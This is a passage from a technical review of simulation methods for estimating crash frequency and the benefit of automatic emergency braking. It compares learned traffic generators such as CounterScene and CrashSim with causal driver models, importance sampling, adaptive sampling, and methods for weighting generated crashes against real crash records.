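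In the highway test, the raw crash rate was 3.2 per 1,000 runs, about 20,000 times the natural rate. After weighting, the rate of each crash type and the distribution of speed differences at impact agreed with those from the natural simulation. About 91,000 runs were enough, whereas natural traffic would have required roughly 2,100 times as many. The researchers also tested a real car running open-source driving software among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. This testing needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, whereas natural traffic would have required more than 20 million on each.

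These comparisons show that the accelerated test gives the same result as the simulated natural traffic in less time, but not that the simulated traffic matches real traffic. If sharp cut-ins are half as frequent in the traffic model as on real roads, the weighted rate will miss about half of the crashes they cause, however many runs the analyst adds. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a later platform from Michigan that sets the frequency of dangerous behaviour from real crash data and then speeds up the test with dense reinforcement learning.

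### Predicting crashes at five intersections

In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (June 2026) used microsimulation, which simulates each vehicle separately, to model five intersections with traffic lights in Leeds, England. They compared the results with police-reported crashes between vehicles from 2021 to 2023, but did not use local crash records to fit the traffic model.

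They used a commercial learned model, trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries, and a traditional rule-based model with its default settings. With each model, they simulated the morning peak hour at each intersection five times, using traffic volumes close to the sensor counts.

The researchers did not rely on simulated crashes alone. They looked for conflicts, moments when two vehicles would soon collide if neither changed course, and recorded the shortest time to collision in each. From these they estimated how often the time would reach zero, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from ordinary high water. The probability that a conflict below a threshold of u seconds becomes a crash is

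(1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ describes the spread of the most dangerous conflicts and ξ the shape of the curve at its extreme end.

When Liu and colleagues estimated crash frequency separately for each of the five simulated hours and averaged the results, the learned model's predictions fell within the 95% confidence interval of the recorded crash frequency at all five intersections. At the most dangerous one, the model predicted 4.25 crashes a year, and police had recorded 2.67. The rule-based model and a second one they tried produced zero or invalid estimates at every intersection. Earlier studies had obtained useful predictions from such rules, but only after calibrating them to recordings from the same intersections. The learned model needed no local calibration, which is an advantage when the intersection doesn't exist yet.

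Five out of five is still weak evidence, because the police had recorded only 17 crashes across all the intersections and the confidence intervals are wide. Guessing 1.5 crashes a year for every intersection would also have been right five times. The method also treats every hour of the year like the morning peak.

The results also depend on the statistical method. When the researchers combined the conflicts from all five hours before fitting the curve, only three of the five predictions were within the interval. At one intersection, the threshold was 1.5 s, σ was 0.42 and ξ was −0.33. The expression in brackets is then 1 − 0.33 × 1.5/0.42 ≈ −0.18, which means that the fitted curve ends before the time to collision reaches zero. The curve therefore gives a crash probability of zero, although the intersection had two crashes in three years. Li, Cao and colleagues had objected to extreme value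 methods because they depend on strong assumptions about the end of the curve that are hard to verify.

Liu and colleagues also counted the crashes that the learned model produced in five hours at each intersection. It produced none at three intersections. At the other two, the counts scaled up to 1,752 and 47,304 crashes a year, compared with 0.67 and 2.67 in reality. The zeros mean little, because even a perfect simulator would almost always produce no crashes in five hours at a place that has one a year. The high figures are more informative. The lower one reflects a single crash in five hours, but the higher one reflects 27, at a place where the police recorded eight in three years.

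This fits Yan and colleagues' finding, before they added their correction, that a network trained on everyday driving can reproduce conflicts well and still get crashes badly wrong. Running more simulation would also be slow. Each simulated hour took about ten hours to compute, so simulating a year at one intersection would take ten years on the same set-up. The learned model also lacked speeds above 10 m/s (36 km/h), perhaps because its training data contained few of them. That would be a serious gap for estimating injuries.

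### How to steer a generator

Other researchers start from a safe scene and change it until vehicles collide. Many of them use diffusion models, the kind of model behind many image generators. For traffic, guided diffusion works like this:

1. Take recorded vehicle paths and add random noise in small steps until nothing of the paths remains.
2. Train a network to estimate the added noise at each step, given the road and the vehicles' earlier movements.
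3. To create new traffic, start with pure noise and remove the estimated noise a little at a time, until plausible paths emerge.
4. To steer the result, define a score for the wanted outcome, such as the distance between two cars at a certain moment. While removing the noise, repeatedly shift the paths slightly in the direction that lowers the score.

The network keeps the paths close to normal driving, while the score steers the cars toward a collision. If the score has too much influence, the cars move in ways no driver would choose, and if it has too little, nothing dangerous happens. Much of the research is about producing more collisions without making the driving less realistic.

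### CounterScene

Jing, Hao and colleagues (March 2026) try to do this in *CounterScene* by changing as little as possible. They look for the vehicle whose behaviour keeps a scene safe, such as a car waiting at a side road, and generate a version of the scene in which it doesn't wait.

For vehicles on crossing paths, they calculate a danger score:

relative speed ÷ (difference in arrival time + 0.5 s).

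Suppose two cars, both at a relative speed of 10 m/s, would cross the tested vehicle's path 1.5 s and 4.5 s after it. Their scores are 5 and 2, so CounterScene changes the first car. For a vehicle in the same lane, the score is the closing speed divided by the shortest distance between the two vehicles. Jing and colleagues call the chosen vehicle causal, but they choose it with these formulas and don't test what would happen if each of the other vehicles behaved differently.

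CounterScene then removes the chosen vehicle's safety margins while the diffusion model generates its path. One part of the guidance draws the vehicle towards the point where the paths cross. Another part reduces the difference in arrival time during the second half of the process. A gap of 2 s shrinks to 1 s halfway through, to 0.4 s after 80% of the steps and to nothing at the end. A third part discourages jerky movements. The guidance applies only to this vehicle, and the others respond as the trained model predicts.

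A test on 100 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of urban driving recordings, compared CounterScene with five other generators. Over simulations of 8 to 10 s, CounterScene caused collisions in 22.7% of cases, compared with 15.3% for STRIVE, an older method that searches for paths leading to a crash, and 12.3% for CCDiff, another diffusion method with a causal component. CounterScene's paths also stayed closer to the recordings, deviating by 1.88 m on average, compared with 2.09 m for CCDiff and 2.72 m for STRIVE.

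On nuPlan, a dataset not used for training, CounterScene's advantage in collisions disappeared. After 7 s, CounterScene and CCDiff had each caused collisions in 40.2% of cases, and over shorter periods CCDiff had caused more. CounterScene's paths were still closer to the recordings.

Jing and colleagues also varied only how the vehicle was chosen. Their formulas led to collisions in 11.0% of cases and a random choice in 10.0%, which is hardly a difference with 100 scenes. But the average deviation was 0.72 m with the formulas and 1.02 m with the random choice, so choosing the right vehicle mainly reduces how far the generator has to bend the vehicle's path. Timing had more influence on the number of collisions. Without the shrinking gap in arrival times, the collision rate fell from 11.0% to 7.5%.

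Realism is measured as deviation from recordings of safe driving, so a small deviation means that the generator changed little, not that the crash resembles a real one. CounterScene uses no crash data, and Jing and colleagues did not compare its collisions with any. A driver who fails to give way might brake at the last moment, but the guidance does nothing to produce such braking.

### CrashSim

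*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this weakness with CrashSim, which takes the movements before impact from real crashes. There are too few detailed crash records to train a general generator, so Peng and colleagues train its diffusion model on ordinary driving from the nuScenes dataset and keep the crashes in a small searchable library.

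The library contains reconstructed crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, sorted into 16 types from an NHTSA classification. CrashSim uses it as follows.

1. A model that can process both images and text (GPT-4o) receives a bird's-eye view of the scene, a written description and statistics on how common each type of crash is. It picks a vehicle that could plausibly come into conflict with the tested vehicle, and a behaviour that could cause the conflict.
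2. CrashSim searches the library for a similar event. It compares the type of conflict, the circumstances and the first 2 s of movement.
3. It takes the next 6 s of the real event, expressed as distances travelled and changes in direction every half second, and applies them from the chosen vehicle's current position. This produces a path to aim for.
4. The diffusion model generates the traffic. Its guidance rewards a path close to the real one, similar timing of the driver's response, a collision or near-collision, a plausible route and staying on the road.
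5. CrashSim makes several versions and keeps the one with the best score.

The response timing comes from rules about distance, closing speed and braking. Peng and colleagues infer the stage they call "risk awareness" from how the vehicles move, not from video of the driver's face.

In real crashes, vehicles brake more and more as the impact approaches. CrashSim reproduced this, while vehicles mostly accelerated into the collision in STRIVE and in LD-scene, a diffusion method guided by a language model. Emergency responses took up 32% of the time before and during real crashes, 22% with CrashSim, and 12% with a version of CrashSim without its crash library, so the library closed half of the gap to real crashes.

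The researchers compared the mix of crash types using total variation distance, the share of crashes that would have to change category for two distributions to match. The distance between CrashSim and real crashes was 9.3%, and it rose to 28.1% when they removed the model that interprets the scene. CrashSim still produced too high a share of lane-change crashes because the nuScenes recordings contain many cars side by side.

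Some of this agreement is built in, because CrashSim receives crash-type statistics and copies movements from SHRP2. A comparison with crashes from a source CrashSim did not use would be more convincing. Most of the SHRP2 crashes are also mild, so copying them does not guarantee realistic movements before severe crashes.

Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to make nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and tested five planners on it. A planner is the software that chooses an automated vehicle's path. On a normalised scale, the planners' performance differed by 0.08 on ordinary nuScenes scenes and by 0.58 on nuCrash, so nuCrash is good at revealing differences between them. However, the researchers generated the scenarios around the recorded path of the tested vehicle and used the same fixed set for all five planners. The set therefore loses much of the benefit of learned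 traffic, which is that it can react to the tested vehicle. The researchers list more reactive traffic as future work.

### Building scenarios from crash reports

*CrashAgent* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) starts from a recorded crash instead of a safe scene. It uses models that process text and images to turn the written reports and sketches in CISS, the American crash sample, into a road layout and a script for each vehicle. A search program then adjusts numbers in the scripts, such as initial positions, until the same vehicles collide in the same order as in the report.

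In a test on 50 reports, 92% of the scenarios ended in a crash, compared with 8% when a model wrote the script without this help. But the search aims for a collision, so the high rate is weak evidence that the speeds and distances are correct. In a separate test on 100 reports, the system got the number of lanes right in only about half.

### Why each scenario needs a weight

An unrepresentative mix of crashes can greatly distort the estimated benefit of AEB. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 real crashes are rear-end crashes and 100 are crossing crashes, and that AEB would avoid 60% of the rear-end crashes and 10% of the crossing crashes. It would then avoid 55% of all real crashes. If a steered generator produces 200 rear-end crashes and 800 crossing crashes, the estimate at the same avoidance rates falls to 20%.

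| | Rear-end | Crossing | Total | Avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real crashes | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 550 (55%) |
| Generated crashes | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |
| Real crashes per generated crash | 4.5 | 0.125 | | |
| Generated crashes after weighting | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 550 (55%) |

Without weights, the analyst would conclude that AEB avoids 20% of crashes instead of 55%. With other proportions, the analyst could overestimate the effect. Producing more crashes with the same generator would not correct the error.

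The estimate can still be wrong when the crash types are in exactly the right proportions. If the generator makes rear-end crashes that are more violent than real ones, and AEB avoids only 30% of them, the weighted estimate is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28%. The weights have to account for everything that affects the benefit, including speed, distance and how hard the driver brakes. CrashSim's close match on crash types therefore doesn't make nuCrash a representative set.

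The methods differ greatly in how much information they give about weights.

| Method | Real-world weight |
|---|---|
| NeuralNDE | Every simulated kilometre counts equally, after calibration to one roundabout |
| Dense reinforcement learning | Each run has a weight relative to the simulated natural traffic |
| Learned microsimulation in Leeds | Predicts crashes per year, but its individual crashes are unreliable |
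| CounterScene | None |
| CrashSim | None for individual scenarios, but the shares of crash types are roughly realistic |
| CrashAgent | None, although the CISS cases it starts from have survey weights |

Weighting a steered generator's scenarios afterwards is hard because, as in importance sampling, the analyst would need to know how likely each scenario is in natural traffic and how likely the generator was to produce it. CounterScene makes 16 versions of each scene and keeps the most dangerous, so its collision rate of 22.7% is not a crash probability for real traffic. In CrashSim, the probability of generating a scenario would also depend on which vehicle the language model picks and which crash the search finds.

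An analyst could instead group the generated crashes by type, speed and other features, and weight each group to match crash records, as in the table for AEB. This works only if the records are representative and the generated set includes every important kind of crash.

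## Methods that combine statistics, machine learning and driver models

Weighting generated crashes to match crash records works only if the records cover every severity, and no single database does. SHRP2 has few severe crashes, while GIDAS and CISS leave out many mild ones. *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range* (Wu, Flannagan and colleagues, 2024) combines all three to generate rear-end crashes. Speeds, distances and braking come from statistical distributions fitted to real crashes, but a driver model determines how the following driver responds.

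Other researchers keep a crash-causation model like that of Bärgman and colleagues, and use machine learning only to choose which cases to simulate. Both methods leave the main steps open to inspection and use data or machine learning only for limited tasks within them.

### The car in front

In *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation*, Wu, Flannagan and colleagues (2023) found no good evidence that the lead car in a rear-end crash brakes at a constant rate, as analysts often assume. They examined recordings from 132 struck cars, 83 in SHRP2 and 49 in CISS. Some lead drivers braked hard and then gently, or sped up again. Many kept a constant speed or stood still for up to five seconds before the impact.

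The researchers reduce each recording to a few straight lines, at most three in the crash generator. Readings near the impact affect the fit more. One taken 0.3 s before impact counts about 3.6 times as much as one taken 5 s before. Six numbers then describe the lead car's motion: its speed at impact, two accelerations and three durations.

Suppose the lead car travels at 15 m/s for 2 s, brakes at 5 m/s² for 2 s and then at 1 m/s² for 1 s, so that it is moving at 4 m/s when the following car hits it. If an analyst assumed constant braking over those five seconds, the deceleration would be only 2.2 m/s², and the following driver would see the car slow gently from the start instead of sharply after two seconds. This assumption would probably make the crash too easy for both the driver and AEB to avoid.

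### The driver behind

Wu and colleagues combine two existing models for the following car. A car-following model from traffic research controls how the driver speeds up. In the braking model, the driver accumulates evidence as looming exceeds what they expect, and still takes in some of that evidence while looking away. This is closer than a fixed looming threshold to the theory that Markkula and colleagues favour. However, the braking model's settings come from a fit to 13 SHRP2 rear-end events.

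The German data also contained crashes that neither model would produce. In these crashes, both cars were standing still until the driver behind accelerated into the car in front, apparently without noticing it. Such cases make up 9.2% of the weighted reference crashes, so the researchers added a rule for them. The four causes in the model of Bärgman and colleagues don't include this behaviour, which supports the argument that crash data can reveal causes missing from such a list.

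Twelve parameters describe a complete crash. Six describe the lead car and four describe the driver behind: the usual following time, the hardest braking, how long any glance continues past the critical moment, and the time at which an inattentive driver sets off. The other two are the initial distance between the cars and the following car's initial speed.

### Combining the crash records

Few records describe the motion of both cars. Wu and colleagues had 861 German reconstructions of this kind but only 37 SHRP2 crashes. The German crashes are too severe as a group. In 15% of the combined cases, the following car starts at exactly 50 km/h, perhaps because investigators assumed the driver was keeping to the speed limit.

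To correct the mix, the researchers weight the crashes to match reference distributions they built from American data. The standard method is to sort crashes into bins and weight each crash by the target number for its bin divided by the number of recorded crashes in that bin. This fails when a bin is empty, so they use nearest neighbours instead. They draw a case from the reference distribution, find the recorded crashes most like it, and divide a weight of 1 among them, giving more to the closer ones.

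Suppose the reference case has a delta-v of 5 km/h and the two nearest recorded crashes have delta-v values of 4 and 7 km/h. The distances are 1 and 2 km/h, so the first crash receives two thirds of the weight and the second one third. After many draws, a crash that was never among the nearest has no weight. In one step of the procedure, this removed 200 of 524 crashes.

The weights can change the relationships in the data considerably. They raised the correlation between the two cars' initial speeds from 0.53 to 0.78. But where mild crashes are missing, similar crashes have to represent them, and many of these are German injury crashes. Wu and colleagues therefore have to assume that rear-end crashes happen in much the same way in both countries, even if some kinds are more common in one.

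They then sort the weighted crashes into six groups by which car is initially faster, whether either car is stationary, and whether the following driver brakes. They fit simple distributions with linear correlations to each group. Wu explains that there was too little data for machine-learning methods that generate whole trajectories, and that an analyst can check whether a correlation makes physical sense.

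### Simulating and reweighting

To simulate a crash, the program pairs a lead-car speed profile with a set of initial speeds, distance and braking. It then tries different following times and glances until the cars collide between 4.8 and 5.2 s after the start, because the crash records cover five seconds. Many combinations never produce such a crash, so those that remain are no longer in the right proportions.

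Wu and colleagues correct this with iterative proportional fitting, which adjusts the weights to match one known total after another. In an invented example, a program generates 100 crashes. According to the crash records, 70 should be at low speed and 30 at high speed, and the driver should brake in 60 of the 100.

| | Low speed, braking | Low speed, no braking | High speed, braking | High speed, no braking |
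|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 30 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| After matching speed | 42 | 28 | 24 | 6 |
| After matching braking | 38.2 | 32.9 | 21.8 | 7.1 |
| After many rounds | 37.4 | 32.6 | 22.6 | 7.4 |

The first step multiplies the low-speed crashes by 70/50 and the high-speed crashes by 30/50. There are now 66 crashes with braking and 34 without, so the second step multiplies these by 60/66 and 40/34. This changes the low-speed and high-speed totals to 71.1 and 28.9, slightly off their targets of 70 and 30, so the procedure repeats both steps. After a few rounds, both sets of totals match their targets. Each low-speed crash without braking then counts as 32.6/20 = 1.63 crashes.

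The fitting needs only the totals for each feature, not the number of crashes with each combination of features. This is useful when no database contains all twelve parameters, but the simulation then determines how some of them are related. In the example, the ratio (30 × 10)/(20 × 40) = 0.375 describes the relationship between speed and braking, and it is the same in the last row as in the first. The fitting therefore does not correct an error in that relationship. A combination with no generated crashes also stays empty, since multiplying zero by any weight gives zero.

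Another problem is that Wu and colleagues take their target for glances from ordinary driving. Long glances make crashes more likely, so glances in crashes should be longer than average. If 10% of glances were long and these were ten times as likely to end in a crash, they would account for 53% of crashes. Weighting the crashes to match ordinary driving would reduce their share to 10%. The generated set therefore probably contains too few long glances, which would be a serious fault in a study of driver monitoring.

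### How well the generated crashes match

Wu published 5,000 of these crashes in the *QUADRIS project pre-crash/near-crash dataset*, which gives the following distance and both cars' speeds over time. Wu and colleagues compared the crashes with the reference data in 61 Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which measure the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Only two tests showed a significant difference at the 5% level, and the researchers note that about three would do so by chance.

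The larger of the two differences is probably not due to chance, though. Among crashes that begin with both cars stationary, the statistic for the initial distance was 0.50, so the cumulative shares differed by 50 percentage points at some distance. This group makes up 16% of the reference crashes. Wu and colleagues attribute both differences to the car-following model, which cannot reproduce aggressive acceleration. A stationary driver in the simulation doesn't set off until the gap is large enough, so the simulation produces too few crashes in which a driver sets off with a small gap.

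Most of the other tests concern parameters that the weighting was meant to match, so agreement is weak evidence of realism. Delta-v is a better check because the final weighting didn't target it. The largest gap was 12 percentage points and was not statistically significant, but with only 130 reference crashes the test could easily miss a real difference. Wu later developed equivalence tests for this reason. The struck car's delta-v reaches 50 km/h in the generated set, compared with 27 km/h in the SHRP2 crashes, so the generated set covers severe crashes much better.

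An analyst can use the distance, speeds, glance and braking in a generated crash to trace how it developed, and can simulate the crash again with AEB. But Wu and colleagues took most of these values from crash records and then weighted the results to match those records. A realistic delta-v distribution is therefore much weaker evidence that the driver model is right than it would be for an untuned model.

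### Learning which crashes to simulate

A crash-causation model needs no such fitting, but each additional cause multiplies the number of simulations. In *Evaluation of adaptive sampling methods in scenario generation*, Yang, Imberg and colleagues (2025) applied a model of glances and braking to 44 Swedish rear-end crashes from Volvo's database. With 67 glance lengths and 15 levels of braking, each crash has 1,005 combinations. Running every combination for all 44 crashes, with and without AEB, takes 88,440 simulations, and a third cause with ten levels would raise this to 884,400.

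The researchers ran the full set once to get the correct answer, then tested how closely smaller samples could approach it. Their main method was active sampling.

1. Simulate each original crash with the longest glance and the weakest braking, to find its highest possible impact speed.
2. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the results so far. It predicts whether an untested combination leads to a crash and how much AEB would help.
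3. Use these predictions to give each combination a probability of selection.
4. Select a small batch at random and simulate it with the driver model, with and without AEB.
5. Estimate the benefit of AEB, giving less weight to combinations that had a high probability of selection.
6. Return to step 2 until the estimate is precise enough.

The probability of selection in step 3 is proportional to

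w × √(p × [(y − m)² + s²]),

where w is the probability of the glance and braking in the causation model, p the predicted probability of a crash without AEB, y the predicted benefit, m the average benefit and s the typical prediction error. The method therefore favours combinations that are common, likely to end in a crash, and unusual in how much AEB helps.

For example, two combinations might be equally common and certain to end in a crash, each with a typical prediction error of 2 km/h. The predicted reduction in impact speed is average for the first and 10 km/h above average for the second. The square roots are √(2² + 0²) = 2 and √(2² + 10²) ≈ 10.2, so the program selects the second about five times as often as the first and gives each of its results about a fifth of the weight.

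The forest's predictions only guide which cases to simulate, and the estimate uses the simulated outcomes. If the predictions are poor, the program wastes simulations on uninformative cases, but the weights still correct for how the cases were selected, as long as every combination that can lead to a crash has some chance of selection. Each crash can also still be explained causally, since only the driver model and the AEB software determine the outcome. However, active sampling was most precise for the outcome it was set to estimate, so a sample chosen for the crash avoidance rate is less useful for estimating injury risk.

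An earlier test in *Safety Evaluation Using Counterfactual Simulations* (Yang, 2023) found that active sampling needed almost 50% fewer simulations than ordinary importance sampling, which keeps selection probabilities fixed. The 2025 results are less favourable to the learning. Yang and colleagues added rules that, like the shortcuts of Bärgman and colleagues, work out some results from others, and applied them to the runs with AEB as well. After 6,000 simulations, these rules had reduced the error of active sampling by 32% to 89%, depending on the outcome.

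But importance sampling did about as well as active sampling once it used the same rules. It also did about as well when the researchers sampled each of the 44 crashes separately, so that each contributed equally. In this test, simple knowledge about crashes made the machine learning largely unnecessary. Machine learning may be more useful with more causes, because good fixed probabilities are then harder to choose in advance.

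### Searching for the boundary between crash and no crash

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Grid Designs for Classifying Monotonic Binary Deterministic Computer Simulations*, rely entirely on the fact that longer glances and weaker braking can only make a crash more likely. For a fixed level of braking, the 67 glance lengths therefore have a single threshold above which every glance leads to a crash and below which none does. Repeatedly testing the middle length and discarding half of the remaining range finds this threshold in at most seven simulations.

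An adaptive grid extends this search to two or more causes. It starts with a coarse grid of combinations and makes the grid finer in stages, skipping every point whose result follows from an earlier one. Among the remaining points, it tests the one guaranteed to settle the most others, whichever of the two possible results occurs. In an illustration with two inputs, 16 simulations gave exactly the same information as a fixed grid of 81.

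The advantage of an adaptive grid over a fixed one grows with the required precision. To halve the largest possible uncertain area with two inputs, a fixed grid needs about four times as many simulations and an adaptive grid about twice as many. Bai and colleagues developed the adaptive method for simulations of underwater vehicles breaking through ice, where a single run took nearly ten hours on 120 processor cores. With three inputs, the method needed 29 runs instead of 125, which shortened the work from almost two months to about 12 days.

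They also tested the method on 40 of Volvo's Swedish crashes, each with the same 1,005 combinations of glance and braking. The adaptive grid found the boundary with fewer simulations than the other designs. On artificial test problems with two to four inputs, it clearly beat three active-learning methods, but its advantage faded with more inputs. Those methods didn't use the fact that each input has a one-directional effect, so the comparison doesn't show that an adaptive grid would beat active sampling with the skipping rules of Yang and colleagues.

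An analyst could find one boundary without AEB and another with it, then add up the probabilities of the combinations between them to get the share of crashes avoided. Every part of this calculation can be inspected. However, the boundaries do not give the impact speeds of the remaining crashes, so estimating injuries would take further simulations. The method also runs its simulations one at a time, whereas active sampling can run them in batches.

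The skipping rules also need to be checked for each safety system. Some AEB software might not intervene when the driver is already braking. A driver who brakes slightly could then have a crash that AEB would have prevented if the driver hadn't braked at all. Rules based on the assumption that harder braking always helps would skip the simulation that reveals this problem.

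## Tracing a safety estimate back to its causes

If a simulation shows that AEB avoids 57% of rear-end crashes, the system's developers will want to know why the other 43% still happen. Suppose the driver never responds in 10% of the crashes, and AEB avoids 30% of these but 60% of the others. The overall rate is then 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 60% = 57%. The developers can see that AEB avoids a smaller share of crashes when the driver does nothing, and can investigate why. If later research shows that the driver never responds in 20% of crashes, the developers can correct the estimate to 54% without running another simulation.

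Bärgman and colleagues favour untuned, theory-based models partly because such models allow this kind of analysis, which can show where a system falls short and how to improve it. They consider machine-learning methods far less transparent but did not test this claim. They cite a survey of learned methods, but the only comparison model they ran, the brake-light model, involves no machine learning.

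No later study appears to have made the missing comparison. The closest is by Liu and colleagues, who compared learned and rule-based models of traffic in Leeds. They measured how well each model predicted the number of crashes, but not how well an analyst could explain the predictions, and neither model included drivers' glances or sleepiness.

### What transparency can mean

The argument for transparency is that an analyst can see the mechanism, know where each parameter came from, and trace a single simulated crash back to its cause. These are three separate claims, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

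The mechanism is easy to see in the rear-end model, whose rules fit on a page. In a learned generator, the rule for when a driver brakes is spread over the many numbers in a neural network, and an analyst can't work it out by reading them. But many learned generators also have readable parts. In NeuralNDE, the roundabout simulation, an analyst can look up the probability with which the program lets each type of crash happen. In CounterScene, a one-line formula chooses the dangerous vehicle. An analyst still can't see how the network turns a traffic situation into the next movement.

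Another advantage of the rear-end model is that its parameters can be traced to their sources. For example, Bärgman and colleagues combine every glance length with every level of braking as if the two were unrelated, and they can cite an earlier analysis of SHRP2 that found no relationship between them. But a parameter with a known source can still be inaccurate. The 10% share of non-responding drivers is a round number from the middle of the published range, and the path of the car in front depends on assumptions made by the investigators who reconstructed the crash.

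Analysts usually know a learned generator's training data only as a whole. With the learned model used in Leeds, nobody can easily work out which recordings made a simulated driver accept a small gap. Liu and colleagues ran this model through two functions, one that places the vehicles and one that moves them forward by a time step, and neither function returns the reasons for the movements.

An analyst can trace a simulated crash to its cause by rerunning it with one thing changed. In the earlier example of the driver looking at a phone, shortening the glance by half a second prevents the crash, while braking harder only makes it less severe. With a learned generator, the analyst can slow one vehicle down and check whether the crash still happens. This can identify a cause in the vehicles' movements, but it can't show whether a glance contributed, because the generator doesn't represent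 glances.

Researchers know the cause of a simulated crash for certain only because they put it there, so the cause of a real crash is harder to infer. For one of the German seed crashes, the simulations with a non-responding driver produced a separate peak at a delta-v just above 40 km/h, the same as in the real crash. Bärgman and colleagues take this as a sign that the real driver did not respond, but a driver who looked away until the impact would have crashed at the same speed.

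Analysts can also trace a crash only to causes that the model contains. Bärgman and colleagues suggest that, if glare and blocked views turn out to cause many crashes, analysts could raise the share of non-responding drivers to cover them. This might make the totals more accurate, but analysts would then attribute some crashes to sleepiness when the driver was awake and couldn't see.

### Why matching the recordings is not enough

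A simulation with learned traffic can match real traffic closely and still be wrong about the effect of a change in driver behaviour. Liu and colleagues explain that "human-like" traffic in this field means traffic with the same statistical patterns of movement as real driving, not a model of how drivers make decisions.

Suppose that 10% of drivers take a long glance away from the road, and that 10% of drivers brake late. In one possible world, the drivers who brake late are exactly those who looked away. In another, drivers brake late because they misjudge the closing speed, and looking away makes no difference. The share of late braking is

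P(late) = P(late | long glance) × P(long glance) + P(late | no long glance) × P(no long glance).

The rate of late braking is 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 10% in the first world and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 10% in the second. If the vehicles otherwise move in the same way, a generator trained only on their movements will learn the same traffic in both worlds. But if a driver monitoring system eliminated long glances, late braking would disappear in the first world and stay at 10% in the second.

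More recordings of the same kind would make the 10% figure more precise without showing which world is the real one. Movements may contain some clues, since a driver looking at a phone may drift within the lane. A network could learn to use such clues for prediction, but the analyst would still have no setting to change how long a glance lasts.

*Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (2023) looks for causal links between the decisions of different drivers, such as one braking because another did. This requires data on what would have happened if a driver had acted differently, which no recording contains. The researchers therefore built a simulation based on assumptions about the physics of driving and about how drivers turn their goals into actions. They needed this causal model of how vehicles move before they could look for causal links between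 drivers' decisions.

Training the generator on drivers' glances as well would help. CrashSim's crash library comes from SHRP2, whose cameras filmed drivers' faces, but Peng and colleagues describe each vehicle only by its position, heading and speed. However, drivers choose when to look away, which creates a difficulty. The following invented example of 2,000 encounters with a braking car illustrates it.

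| Gap to the car in front | Driver | Encounters | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Looking away | 300 | 6 (2%) |
| Long | Watching the road | 700 | 0 (0%) |
| Short | Looking away | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| Short | Watching the road | 990 | 99 (10%) |

Looking away raises the risk of a crash at both distances. Yet over all encounters, drivers who looked away crashed less often (9 of 310, or 2.9%) than those who watched the road (99 of 1,690, or 5.9%), because drivers mostly looked away when they had plenty of room.

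If nobody looked away, there would be 100 crashes instead of 108, a 7% reduction. A generator trained on the glances but not the gap would apply the 5.9% rate to everyone and predict 117 crashes, so keeping drivers' eyes on the road would appear to increase crashes. A model that used the correct risks for each distance, but assumed that drivers look away equally often at both distances, would start from 134 crashes instead of 108 and predict a 25% reduction.

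The 25% estimate depends on the same assumption as the 2024 rear-end model, which draws glances from the same distribution at every distance. A model with explicit causes can therefore still give the wrong answer, but a critic can find the assumption and replace it with a better one. In this example, a learned generator that took both the glance and the gap into account could also arrive at 7%, but only if the data included every other influence on when drivers look away.

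The best way to compare the two approaches would be to test them on a real change in driver behaviour. Researchers could build both kinds of model from recordings made before a fleet of cars receives a driver monitoring system, give both models the drivers' new glance pattern, and compare their predictions with what happens afterwards. The reference crashes that Wu and colleagues assembled could show which model produces more realistic rear-end crashes, but they don't include data from before and after such a change.

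### How untuned the rear-end model is

The rear-end model's match with real crash data is stronger evidence if the model is untuned, but two of the researchers' choices make it less clear that it is.

The first concerns the glance data. The researchers began with a Swedish study in which 20 Volvo employees drove on a main highway between Gothenburg and Kungälv. They used 40 s of ordinary driving from each person, about 13 minutes in total, and the longest glance away from the road lasted 2.6 s. When they realised how much the longest glances matter, they switched to the SHRP2 data, which cover about 15 hours of driving and include much longer glances. The simulated crashes then matched GIDAS better.

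There were good reasons to switch datasets, regardless of the effect on the match. Thirteen minutes of driving is too little to capture rare behaviour, and the Swedish drivers knew they were in an experiment, so they may have been more careful than usual. But the researchers don't say whether they had already compared the first version with GIDAS. If they had, they chose between the two datasets knowing which one fitted better, which is a mild form of tuning even though nobody adjusted a parameter.

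The other choice is the share of drivers who never respond. After a correction for mild crashes that GIDAS leaves out, the simulated crashes had a mean delta-v of 17.50 km/h, against 17.84 km/h for the real ones. Bärgman and colleagues calculate that raising the share of non-responding drivers from 10% to 13.5% would make the two means equal. They kept 10%, although 13.5% is also well within the published range of 6.6% to 20%.

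An exact match obtained in this way would not have been evidence for the model, because non-responding drivers have much more severe crashes than the others and an analyst could reach a wide range of means by changing their share. However, the result doesn't depend much on the choice of 10%. If the mean keeps changing at the same rate, it would be about 0.7 km/h too low with a share of 6.6% and about 0.6 km/h too high with a share of 20%.

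Changing the glance data shifted the mean delta-v by 1.4 km/h, changing the looming threshold shifted it by 0.49 km/h, and changing the response time shifted it by 0.38 km/h. All three shifts are larger than the 0.34 km/h difference between the model and GIDAS, so a match this close is partly luck. It is more reasonable to conclude that the model comes within 1 or 2 km/h of the real mean for a range of plausible settings. Even this depends on how the researchers corrected for the missing mild crashes. They assumed that 70% of rear-end crashes injure nobody, and varying this figure between 55% and 85% moves the corrected mean by about 2.6 km/h, more than any of the other three changes.

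Bärgman and colleagues regard the small effects of the threshold and the response time as a sign that the model is robust. That is fair for average severity, but an estimate of a system's benefit can be much more sensitive to the same inputs. For example, an ideal monitoring system that ends every glance after 3 s would prevent many crashes with the SHRP2 data but none with the Swedish data, because no driver in the Swedish study looked away for that long. The choice of glance data therefore determines whether this system has any benefit, even though it has only a modest effect on the mean delta-v.

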